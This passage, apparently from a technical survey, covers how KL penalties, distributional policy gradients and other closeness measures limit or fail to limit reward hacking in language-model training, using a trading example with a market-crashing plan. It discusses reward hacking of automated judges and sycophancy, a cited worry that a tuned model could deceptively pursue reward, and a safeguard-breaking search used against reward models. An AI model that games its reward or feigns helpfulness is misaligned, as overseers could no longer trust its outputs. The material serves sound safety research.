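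*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such errors go unnoticed. In its simplified model, the base model rarely produces bad outputs, and an automated judge scores them γ points higher than good ones. The judge's average error on ordinary samples is tiny because bad outputs are rare. But if a fraction ε of the base model's outputs are bad, bad outputs make up most of the target distribution once γ/β exceeds ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.7 points is enough.

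One proposal is to have experts label outputs from a distribution that covers what a model might produce after training on any reward close to the judge's, instead of samples from the base model. The developers then use these labels to correct the judge before the final training. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this method reduced reward hacking, while correcting the judge with base-model samples left it in place.

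The trading example shows why this could work. A designer who inspects 100 of the traders' plans will probably miss plan E, but one who inspects five plans sampled from the target at β = 1 has a 99.8% chance of seeing it. The designer must inspect these plans without carrying them out, and someone must be able to recognize a market crash from a description. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically can't verify.

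### What training may leave out

Even if the target were perfect, the policy would still have to reach it. At β = 1, a policy that always chooses plan E is only 0.35 nats from the target in reverse KL. But it never chooses the plans that make up the other 30% of the target, so its forward KL is infinite. A developer who watched only the training objective would see a score of 3.09 out of a possible 3.44 and might stop training.

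Training can also miss plan E, because the policy learns from its own samples. If it starts by copying the traders, its first 200 samples have about an 82% chance of not including E. Until E is sampled, training can fit the target only on the other four plans. A policy that fit those perfectly would have an expected true utility of 2.76, better than any quantilizer in this example. This would look like a success for the KL penalty, but the policy would be safe because it had not yet sampled E. With longer training, it would eventually sample E and lose that safety.

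Textbooks call reverse KL's tendency to settle on one cluster of likely outputs "mode-seeking". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a benefit, because the policy can move one cluster towards the target without changing the rest of what it learned earlier. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the label is misleading for large models, which are flexible enough to fit every cluster, and that when they do settle on one, the main cause is the target distribution.

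The target distribution keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the base model. If the base model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another and both get the same reward, a perfectly trained policy does too, and weakening the KL penalty doesn't change this ratio.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer. In most of these runs the answer was 1, which the base model already preferred, but in the others it was 2. The target distribution favours 1 in every run, which suggests that it doesn't fully explain the results. Training itself probably amplified chance differences.

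Their remedy changes the rewards of all answers above a threshold so that the target gives them all equal probability. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The method also improved scores on creative questions from a reward model not used in training, and raised the average number of promising molecules found in a drug design task.

However, this remedy can reduce safety. With a threshold of 3 in the trading example, it makes plans C, D and E equally likely. At β = 2, the probability of E rises from 5.3% to 18%, because the method is designed to cancel the traders' reluctance to choose E.

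*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the policy can't collapse, because it proves that the optimum gives every action some probability if the base distribution does. The proof is correct, but those probabilities can be too small to matter. In the trading example at β = 0.1, a policy matching the target would choose plan D about once in 2 × 10²⁴ decisions.

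Reversing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. If developers penalize KL(b ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ b), the best policy is no longer the exponential target. It gives each output a probability of

β · b(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 2, this gives plan E about 75% instead of 5.3%. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some popular training code may have estimated this penalty by accident. It is also a different method from training a policy to minimize forward KL to a chosen target.

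### Other routes to the same target

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the target gives

r(x) = β ln( p*(x) / b(x) ) + β ln Z.

When developers subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the unknown Z cancels. They can therefore use the policy's own log ratios as rewards. Training adjusts the policy until

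β ln( π(x) / b(x) ) − β ln( π(y) / b(y) )

correctly predicts how often people prefer x to y. Dandapanthula and colleagues treat DPO and RLHF as having the same ideal solution, given the Bradley–Terry assumption. DPO therefore inherits errors in the human comparisons. If judges always prefer the more profitable trade, they teach the model to favour plan E whether or not anyone trains a reward model.

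A developer can also leave the model unchanged and sample from the target when a user asks a question. Exact sampling is usually intractable. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that it would take time only proportional to the text's length if the sampler had an exact score for every partial text, but real systems have to estimate these scores.

Soft best-of-n is a simple approximation that Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, build on. The system draws n responses from the base model and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) quotes a bound on how far the soft version is from the target:

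KL(p* ‖ sampler) ≤ ln( 1 + V/(n · Z²) ),

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base distribution. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n once n is large. In the trading example at β = 1, it is still 3.9 nats for n = 10 and falls to 0.4 only at n = 1,000.

A poor approximation is safer here. Soft best-of-10 can choose plan E only if one of its ten draws is E, which happens about 1% of the time, whereas the exact target chooses E 70% of the time. Soft best-of-n, like ordinary best-of-n, makes an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. Drawing more samples improves the approximation but gradually weakens this protection.

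Wang and colleagues also treat the target as a compromise between two models, the base model and an imaginary one defined by the reward. They adjust each model's weight using a small set of reliably scored examples, and allow a negative weight for a reward that favors the wrong outputs. This tests the strength of the evidence instead of assuming it, although a small set could easily miss an error as rare as plan E.

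For longer tasks, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, run several copies of an agent in parallel. A separate network estimates how much reward each copy will earn. At certain steps, the system drops unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones, which moves the group towards the target distribution. This works even if the developers can't see or change the agent's weights. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method. In their experiments, however, Hwang and colleagues may keep only the best run. That final choice maximizes over the available runs, so the output no longer follows the target distribution.

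### Is the trained model still a predictor?

The formula describes how often a trained model gives each response, but many internal processes could produce the same frequencies. One possibility, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, but now predicts text under some added condition. If this is true, developers can try to choose a safe condition. Hubinger and colleagues fear that the model could instead be an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively, and gives the same responses during training.

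They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. A predictor that learns to imitate a helpful agent has to represent how that agent pursues its goals. Further training might keep that part of the predictor and discard the rest. They think a KL penalty could help prevent this by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine the condition. A reward for having a cat in a camera's view corresponds to the clear condition that there is a cat. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". On the training prompts, both could give the same responses and have the same KL from the base model, so the penalty would not favour either.

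## Distributional policy gradients: writing down the target first

When designers use a KL penalty, their choice of reward and β determines a target distribution, but they never have to write it down. With distributional policy gradients (DPG), designers first write a formula for the distribution they want, then train the policy to match it.

The name "distributional policy gradients" (DPG) is easily confused with distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system predicts the whole range of total rewards an action might lead to, instead of only the average. Such a system is usually still a maximizer, because it picks the action with the highest average. The 2019 paper that introduced DPG, by Tetiana Parshakova, Jean-Marc Andreoli and Marc Dymetman, adds to the confusion because its title is *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*.

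### Defining the target

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, turned DPG into a general way to control what a language model writes. Designers choose some features of a text, such as whether it mentions a woman, and state how often each should occur. Many distributions would meet these requirements, and the target p* is the one closest to the base model b, as measured by KL(p* ‖ b).

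If every text has to meet a condition, the formula is

P(x) = b(x) · φ(x),

where φ(x) is 1 if the text meets the condition and 0 if it does not. This removes the failing texts and keeps the rest in their base proportions. The values of P add up to Z, the share of the base model's texts that pass, so p*(x) = P(x)/Z. Researchers call an unnormalized formula like P an energy-based model.

If a feature should occur at a certain rate, the formula is

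P(x) = b(x) · exp( λ φ(x) ),

and the weight λ has to be fitted. In one experiment, only 7.4% of the base model's biographies were about women, and the designers wanted 50%. The base odds are 0.074 to 0.926, or about 0.08, so they have to grow by a factor of 12.5, which makes λ equal to ln 12.5, or about 2.53. After rescaling, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before, and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely. This target is 0.65 nats from the base model, and any other distribution with half women is further away. The proportions within each group don't change. If most of the women in the base model's biographies were singers, the target would contain many more singers.

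With several features, the exponent is a sum with one term per feature. To fit the weights, the system draws a large sample of texts from the base model and counts each text in proportion to its exponential factor. It then adjusts the weights until every feature has the desired rate in the reweighted sample.

The exponential formula is the KL-penalty target with λφ(x) in place of r(x)/β. Korbak and colleagues point out that pure reward maximization cannot express a requirement that half of the biographies be about women. A KL-penalized reward can express it, since a reward of one point for each biography of a woman has exactly the right optimum if β is 0.40. With DPG, the designers state the rate and the fitting procedure finds the weight, so nobody has to find the right β by trial and error.

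### The forward-KL gradient

The formula can score any text, but it cannot write one. To get a model that can, DPG minimizes the forward KL from target to policy. As in behavioural cloning, only the log-loss term − Σ p*(x) ln π(x) depends on the policy, so the gradient with respect to the network's weights is

∇KL(p* ‖ π) = − Σ p*(x) ∇ ln π(x).

Estimating this directly would take samples from the target, which nobody has. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(x) turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

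∇KL(p* ‖ π) = − E_π[ ( p*(x)/π(x) ) · ∇ ln π(x) ].

The system samples texts from the policy and makes each one more likely, weighting each text by its target probability divided by its probability under the policy. A text that the policy writes half as often as it should gets a weight of 2, and one that it writes twice as often as it should gets 0.5.

Ordinary policy-gradient methods use the same update with a reward in place of this weight, so it is tempting to read the weight as a reward. But its average under the policy is

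Σ π(x) · p*(x)/π(x) = Σ p*(x) = 1

for any policy that covers the target, which leaves nothing to maximize. As the policy writes a text more often, the text's weight falls. The gradient of the average has an extra term for this fall, and it exactly cancels the DPG update. No fixed reward would reproduce the update either, because maximizing one pushes all the probability onto the best-scoring outputs, whereas forward KL is smallest when the policy equals the target.

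Even when the policy matches the target and every weight is 1, each sampled text still contributes to the update, and these contributions cancel only on average. Korbak and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, a technique from reinforcement learning. With the unnormalized formula P, the baseline is Z. After the subtraction, the update makes texts that the policy writes too often less likely. The usual baseline in ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy's average reward, changes with every update, but Z is constant, so the system can pool estimates of it from the whole of training.

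### Finding rare texts

Suppose one in 10,000 texts from the base model meets the condition. A batch of 512 then has about a 5% chance of containing one, and that text has a weight of 10,000. Training would go through long stretches without any useful signal, interrupted by very large jumps.

Khalifa and colleagues reduce this problem with an algorithm called KL-adaptive DPG. It samples from a separate proposal distribution q, which starts as a copy of the base model. With the baseline that Korbak and colleagues added, each round has four steps:

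1. Draw a batch of texts from q.
2. Update the policy, giving each text the weight P(x)/q(x) − Z · π(x)/q(x). Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the texts came from q.
3. Average P(x)/q(x) over the batch to get a new estimate of Z, and combine it with the earlier estimates.
4. Estimate the forward KL from the target to the policy and from the target to q. If the policy is closer, replace q with a copy of it.

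As q improves, more of its samples meet the condition and their weights shrink. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on three words that appeared in roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 texts. Training was faster with an adaptive proposal than with a fixed one, and the difference was larger for rarer words. The method still needs q to produce an occasional success at the start.

### Experiments with GPT-2

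Khalifa and colleagues first tested 17 yes/no conditions on GPT-2's output. Nine required a particular word, four required any word from a list, and four required a classifier to assign a label such as "very positive". They compared DPG with a KL-penalized method and with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that maximizes expected reward.

Comparing DPG with a version of REINFORCE isolates the difference between matching and maximizing, because both used the same formula P. DPG treated P as a distribution to match, and REINFORCE treated it as a reward. On the "very positive" task, REINFORCE produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The KL-penalized policy produced that sentence 4,418 times. DPG had the best overall diversity across the 17 tasks, but its average rate of meeting the condition was still below 100% after 30,000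 training steps.

The next experiments used a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. In one run, the target was for half of the generated biographies to be about women, and another run used target rates for four professions at once.

| Feature | Desired rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
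| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

All five rates moved in the right direction, but three remained well short of their targets. When the goal was biographies only of scientists, half of them women, 74.7% of the results were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. Khalifa and colleagues describe these increases as "just the right amount", which overstates the result. Some of the shortfall may come from the target itself, because they stopped fitting the weights when the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single feature, this would accept a target with only 40% women.

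They also checked whether the algorithm caused the failures on yes/no conditions. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and trained a model on most of these with ordinary supervised training. When the model best predicted held-out examples, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised the percentage, but the model began to memorize its examples. Some conditions are evidently hard for a small language model to learn by any method that keeps it close to its original distribution.

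Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten similar tasks. This table shows the results for one of them, in which every text had to contain a word from a list about science. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much the samples resemble one another, so a lower score means more varied samples.

| Method | Texts that pass | KL from target to policy (nats) | KL from policy to base (nats) | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
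| Base model | 6% | 2.79 | 0 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 140.02 | 66.68 | 0.97 |
| KL-penalized training | 100% | 6.10 | 5.88 | 0.90 |
| DPG | 52% | 2.27 | 2.89 | 0.87 |
| DPG with baseline | 54% | 1.78 | 2.11 | 0.86 |

The baseline improved the pass rate in seven of the ten tasks. It helped most with small batches. On the "amazing" task with 256 texts per batch, DPG with the baseline reached a 50% pass rate after a million samples, and DPG without it never did.

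Based on this table, a designer would choose DPG for variety and the KL-penalized policy for meeting the condition, since all of the KL-penalized policy's texts passed and nearly half of DPG's failed.

### Why forbidden outputs survive

The low pass rates are partly a consequence of using forward KL. If A is the set of texts that pass, π(A) the probability that the policy writes one of them, and π_A the policy's distribution over passing texts alone, then

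KL(p* ‖ π) = −ln π(A) + KL(p* ‖ π_A).

The first term measures how often the model writes forbidden texts, and the second measures how far the permitted ones are from the right proportions. In the science task, the base model's distance of 2.79 nats comes entirely from the first term, because its passing texts are already in the right proportions. For DPG with the baseline, the first term is −ln 0.54, or 0.62 nats, and the remaining 1.16 nats must come from wrong proportions. Training made forbidden texts less common but moved the permitted ones away from the right proportions.

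These distances are estimates, and some are clearly wrong. On a task that required the word "WikiLeaks", Korbak and colleagues report a forward KL of 0.00 for the KL-penalized policy, although only 68% of its texts contained the word. By the formula above, the true value is at least 0.39.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which forward KL is lower for the policy that breaks the rule more often. The base model chooses almost evenly among three answers. The second is forbidden, so the target probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The untrained base model gives the forbidden answer 34% of the time, while another policy, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, gives it 10% of the time. Forward KL is 0.42 for the base model and 0.57 for the other policy, so training would favour the base model.

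If a reliable checker is available when people use the model, it can discard forbidden outputs. With a 54% pass rate, the system would need about two attempts on average for each accepted text. This doesn't work for conditions that are too slow or expensive to check each time.

### Matching with other divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalized the method to any f-divergence. This family of measures has the form

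D_f(π ‖ p*) = Σ p*(x) · f( π(x)/p*(x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Both directions of KL belong to it, and so does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the target and from the policy to a half-and-half mixture of the two. The training algorithm barely changes. It still samples from the policy, but the weight on each text becomes −f′(π(x)/p*(x)), where f′ is the derivative of f.

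The next table gives this weight for texts that the policy produces too rarely, at the right rate, or too often. Only comparisons within a column matter, because the learning rate can rescale the whole column.

| Target probability ÷ policy probability | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1.96 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.34 | −4.6 |
| 0 (forbidden) | −1 | −0.35 | −∞ |

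Forward KL raises the probability of a neglected text about a hundred times as strongly as it lowers the probability of a forbidden one. This keeps the policy broad, but it also makes training noisy and allows the policy to keep producing forbidden texts. Reverse KL corrects probabilities that are too low and too high equally strongly, except where the target probability is zero and its penalty becomes infinite.

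Go and colleagues found no divergence that was best in every respect. Jensen–Shannon balanced alignment and diversity well, and often beat forward KL by a wide margin. The differences remained as the models grew. Jensen–Shannon may have done well because, as the table shows, its weights for rare texts grow only logarithmically, which should cause fewer extreme updates.

### Theorem proving

Reasoning models made the choice of divergence more important. Developers often train them on problems with automatically checkable answers, and many leave out the KL penalty. The models then succeed more often on the first attempt but may no longer find solutions that the base model could find with enough attempts.

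Kruszewski and colleagues addressed this with a yes/no target that keeps only the correct answers. To approximate it, they use a range of divergences with a parameter α, which runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The weight on an answer is

( ( p*(x)/π(x) )^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α).

When α is just below 1, the exponent is nearly zero, so the power is close to 1 for almost every correct answer and exactly 0 for every incorrect one. The method then behaves like plain reward maximization. The penalty for incorrect answers also rises with α. If a policy gives incorrect answers 2% of the time, they add 0.02 to the divergence at α = 0, 0.2 at α = 0.9 and 2.0 at α = 0.99.

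Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and tested it on 200 held-out problems. GRPO is a popular reward-maximization method that compares several answers to the same problem.

| Training | Success with one attempt | Success within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
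| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Setting α = 0.25 gave the best result within 256 attempts, but it beat GRPO with a strong KL penalty by only three problems. Comparing α = 0.25 with α = 0.999, which had the same target, is more informative. At α = 0.999, the first-attempt score was almost ten points higher and coverage was seven points lower.

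Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. As the previous section described, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target. The Lean results show that training can lose diversity even when the target preserves it, but they don't show that every KL-penalty target preserves diversity. They also don't establish whether the divergences lead to different final policies or only to different paths through training. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training.

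The low-α runs did not minimize their divergences exactly. Training was unstable at α = 0.5 and below without a limit on the weights, so the researchers capped each weight, the power minus 1, at 10. At α = 0, a correct proof that the policy wrote a hundred times too rarely would get a weight of 10 instead of 99. They also estimated Z from only four attempts per problem, although 128 gave no clear improvement.

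### Matching the mixture of answers

Designers sometimes want to control the mixture of outputs without specifying a probability for each one. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, sorts outputs into categories and specifies only how common each category should be. For every prompt, the system generates a group of answers and counts how many fall into each category. Answers get a bonus if their category is too rare and a penalty if it is too common. With forward KL, for example, the bonus or penalty is the category's target share divided by its actual share, minus 1.

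The MaD-RL experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, with solutions in five human languages, and on programming problems in five programming languages. When trained for correctness alone, the model came to answer mostly in Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on the programming problems. MaD-RL combined correctness with one of two target mixtures. One gave all five languages equal shares, and the other excluded two languages, including English in maths and Python in programming, and gave the remaining three equal shares.

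Every version of MaD-RL came closer to the equal mixture than any run trained for correctness alone. The mixture that excluded some languages was harder to match. On the programming problems, the typical Jensen–Shannon divergence from that mixture was 0.006 with the reverse-KL bonus and 0.095 with a bonus based on squared error. Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than after correctness-only training, partly because the targets moved answers into languages that the model handled less well.

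Forward KL did best in a simpler test where the model only had to choose among five valid answers, such as the names of the oceans. But when the prompt didn't list the answers and the target excluded two of them, models trained with forward KL gave invalid answers 24% of the time, compared with 10% for Jensen–Shannon. Kulkarni and colleagues could not explain why reverse KL fitted better when correctness also mattered.

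In some runs, a wanted category fell below 2% of the answers. At a share of 2%, a group of 16 answers has a 72% chance of containing none from that category. If all 16 come from the same category, they get the same bonus, which cancels out when the system compares them, so the reward does nothing to restore the missing category. Each model also needed preliminary training on examples in all five languages, because the original model wrote almost everything in English or Python. Like DPG, MaD-RL can increase only the kinds of output that it samples.

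### What an explicit target does for safety

Designers can examine an explicit target before training begins. They can calculate how much more likely it makes one text than another, and they can later estimate how far the policy is from it, which helps them tell a bad target from a failure of training. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that publishing the target would also make developers more accountable. But the formula contains a language model and often a classifier, both of which are neural networks, so designers cannot tell from reading b(x) · φ(x) which strange texts the classifier accepts.

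A yes/no target makes each accepted output exactly 1/Z times as likely as under the base distribution, so it satisfies the quantilizer's limit on hidden costs, with Z in place of q. The exponential reward target lacks this safety property. If the condition in the trading example is a profit of at least 3 points, the yes/no target is the quantilizer with q = 0.2. When designers raise a single feature from a base rate m to a rate μ, the largest density ratio is μ/m, which is the factor of 6.8 for biographies of women. These limits apply to the target, but a policy with a small forward KL can still make a few harmful outputs far more common than the target does.

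The limit is also weak when the condition is rare. Suppose one base output in a thousand truly meets it, and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Then 91% of the target is outputs that should have been rejected, and a policy that matches the target perfectly will produce them at the same rate. Matching does still keep the policy from collapsing onto the classifier's single worst mistake, which a maximizer might do.

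Constraints on whole collections of outputs are useful for fairness and variety. They are less relevant to disasters such as market crashes, because designers want none at all, and a yes/no condition on each plan already expresses that. An overall rate can also hide a bad pattern. Unless the designers add constraints for each profession, half of all biographies could be about women while every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man.

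If the target is bad, better matching makes the system more dangerous. The exponential target at β = 1 gives plan E a probability of 70%, while the traders give it 0.1%. If the policy starts as a copy of the traders, then the first time it samples E, the forward-KL weight on E is about 704 and the reverse-KL weight is about 6.6. The large weight that helps DPG recover a rare correct proof would also help it learn to crash the market.

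## How much protection each measure of closeness gives

All the methods so far keep a policy close to a base distribution, but they measure closeness differently. One way to compare the measures is to ask how often a new policy at a given distance could lead to a disaster that the base distribution leads to with probability p. For the same policy and the same p, the answer can differ between measures by a factor of almost 100,000.

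### Four bounds

Here, b(x) is the base probability of an outcome x, π(x) is its probability under the new policy, and P is the total probability of disastrous outcomes under the new policy.

**Density ratio.** If π(x) is at most M · b(x) for every outcome, adding up the disastrous outcomes gives

P ≤ M · p.

This is the quantilizer's cost bound, with M = 1/q and a cost of 1 for a disaster.

**Chi-squared divergence.** This measure squares the difference between the density ratio and 1:

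χ²(π ‖ b) = Σ b(x) · ( π(x)/b(x) − 1 )².

It also equals the policy's average density ratio minus 1. The extra probability of disaster, P − p, is the sum of b(x) · (π(x)/b(x) − 1) over the disastrous outcomes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of p · χ², so

P ≤ p + √(p · χ²).

**KL divergence.** Sorting all outcomes into two groups, disaster and no disaster, cannot increase the KL divergence. Therefore

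KL(π ‖ b) ≥ P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln( (1 − P)/(1 − p) ).

The right-hand side is at least P · ln(1/p) − ln 2, because the entropy of a choice between two groups is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

P ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

**Total variation distance.** This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It follows immediately that

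P ≤ p + TV.

The table applies all four bounds to a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a disaster with a probability of one in a million under the base distribution. The last column gives the base probability at which each bound falls to 1%.

| Measure | Quantilizer's distance from base | Bound on P | Base probability needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
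| Chi-squared | 9 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| KL | 2.3 nats | 0.22 | 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| Total variation | 0.9 | 0.90 | None is low enough |

The quantilizer's probability of causing the disaster never exceeds 0.00001. The other rows show how likely the disaster could be under a different policy at the same distance, and those figures are not exaggerated. For example, a policy that causes the disaster 20% of the time and otherwise copies the base distribution is also about 2.3 nats from it.

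At 10 nats, the KL bound rises to 0.77. The KL-penalized GPT-2 policy in the previous section's science task was 5.9 nats from its base model, which gives a bound of 0.48. Making the disaster rarer helps little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the base probability p. Cutting p from one in a million to one in a trillion would only halve the bound.

Cohen and colleagues write that KL regularization keeps bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This is true only when the KL is small compared with ln(1/p), where p is the probability of a bad outcome under the base policy. They also write, correctly, that an outcome with a base probability of zero stays impossible at any finite KL. However, an ordinary language model gives every text some probability, so this rarely helps in practice.

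### Total variation fails even with a perfect base

A limit on total variation lets a policy move up to a fixed amount of probability anywhere, including to outcomes that never occur under the base distribution. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability of an action only if it is optimal for the proxy reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy has raised the probability of a suboptimal action. Moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase the expected reward without increasing the total variation distance, so the policy wasn't the best one.

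In the trading example, a limit of 0.1 lets the policy move 0.1 of probability from plan A, the least profitable plan, to plan E. The policy then crashes the market 10.1% of the time, and its expected true utility is about −8.5. The base distribution is the traders' real behaviour, so imitating them better wouldn't help.

### Large rewards at almost no KL

The KL bound limits how often a policy can produce a rare outcome, but expected reward also depends on how large the reward for that outcome is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can have an enormous proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the base distribution.

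In this model, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(at) · F(t) grows without limit for every a > 0, where F(t) is the probability under the base distribution that X exceeds t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, as is any distribution with an upper limit.

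To construct the policy, choose a large threshold t and a constant c. Scale up all outcomes with errors above t by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes c/t, and scale down the rest. The average error rises by roughly c or more, because the policy now gets an error of at least t in a fraction c/t of cases. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln( 1/F(t) ).

For a heavy-tailed error, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases.

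Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above one million then occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 outputs raises its average proxy reward by at least 100, with a KL of about 0.003 nats. With a threshold of one billion and a frequency of one in 100,000, the gain is at least 10,000 and the KL is 0.0005 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), producing errors above one million once in 10,000 outputs would require a KL of about 100 nats.

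If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy must have almost the same average utility. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while average true utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the average result is no worse than the base policy's. It would also be hard to notice, because someone who read 100 outputs from the first policy above would have a 99% chance of seeing none of the extreme ones.

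The result also applies to language models because each token just extends the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts can therefore be converted into probabilities for each next token.

Other measures of distance detect this policy much more easily. In the example with a threshold of one million, the chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion and the largest density ratio is 10¹⁴. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives

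average error under π − average error under b ≤ √( χ² · variance of X under b ).

If the errors have finite variance, a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain from them. When the probability of an error above t is 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the same construction can produce a large gain with a vanishing chi-squared divergence. Capping the density ratio at M still gives protection in that case, because the average size of the errors is finite and can grow by at most a factor of M.

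### Light tails need independence too

Kwa and colleagues also show that the expected true utility of the optimal KL-penalized policy grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, true utility has no upper limit, and the proxy reward varies continuously. Their formal statement of the theorem leaves out independence, but they say in their discussion that it is required.

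Independence means that knowing an output's true utility gives no information about its error. Without it, selecting for ever higher scores can fail to improve average utility, even when utility and error are both light-tailed and the error averages zero at every level of utility. In one of their examples, true utility follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a utility between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and all other outputs have no error. The highest scores come almost entirely from outputs with mediocre utility and large positive errors, so the average utility returns to zero as selection becomes more extreme.

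The same problem is worse for the five trading plans. Their rewards have an upper limit, so the error is light-tailed, but all of it is on plan E, which has the lowest true utility.

Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, since the features that produce large errors may also make an output worse. They think this likely explains the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed.

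### Selecting outputs above a threshold

Heavy tails are a problem for other measures as well as KL. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that samples from the base distribution but keeps only outputs whose proxy reward is at least t. Like a satisficer that follows the base proportions, this system is a quantilizer, and raising t lowers q.

They again assume that error and utility are independent. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stricter sense than before) and sufficiently heavier than the utility's, expected true utility falls back to the base level as t increases. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit.

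In the first case, where the error is heavy-tailed, an output with an extremely high score is by far most likely to have one extreme error, rather than extreme utility or moderately large amounts of both. The score is therefore almost no evidence of the output's utility. A quantilizer's density-ratio limit still keeps the hidden cost from growing by more than a factor of 1/q, but it doesn't guarantee that stronger selection will bring any benefit.

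### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavy tail, but its scores on the Llama texts, which are closer to what a trained policy would produce, showed no sign of one.

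Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm originally developed to break language models' safeguards. The best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and would gain only about 0.019 points of reward. (The paper prints 0.0257, which doesn't match its other figures.) In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can gain a huge reward with a tiny KL divergence.

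The evidence suggests that these two models have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. The tests also measured rewards, not errors, and they don't show whether error and utility are independent. Rewards based on real-world results could behave differently. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

### Would training find such a policy?

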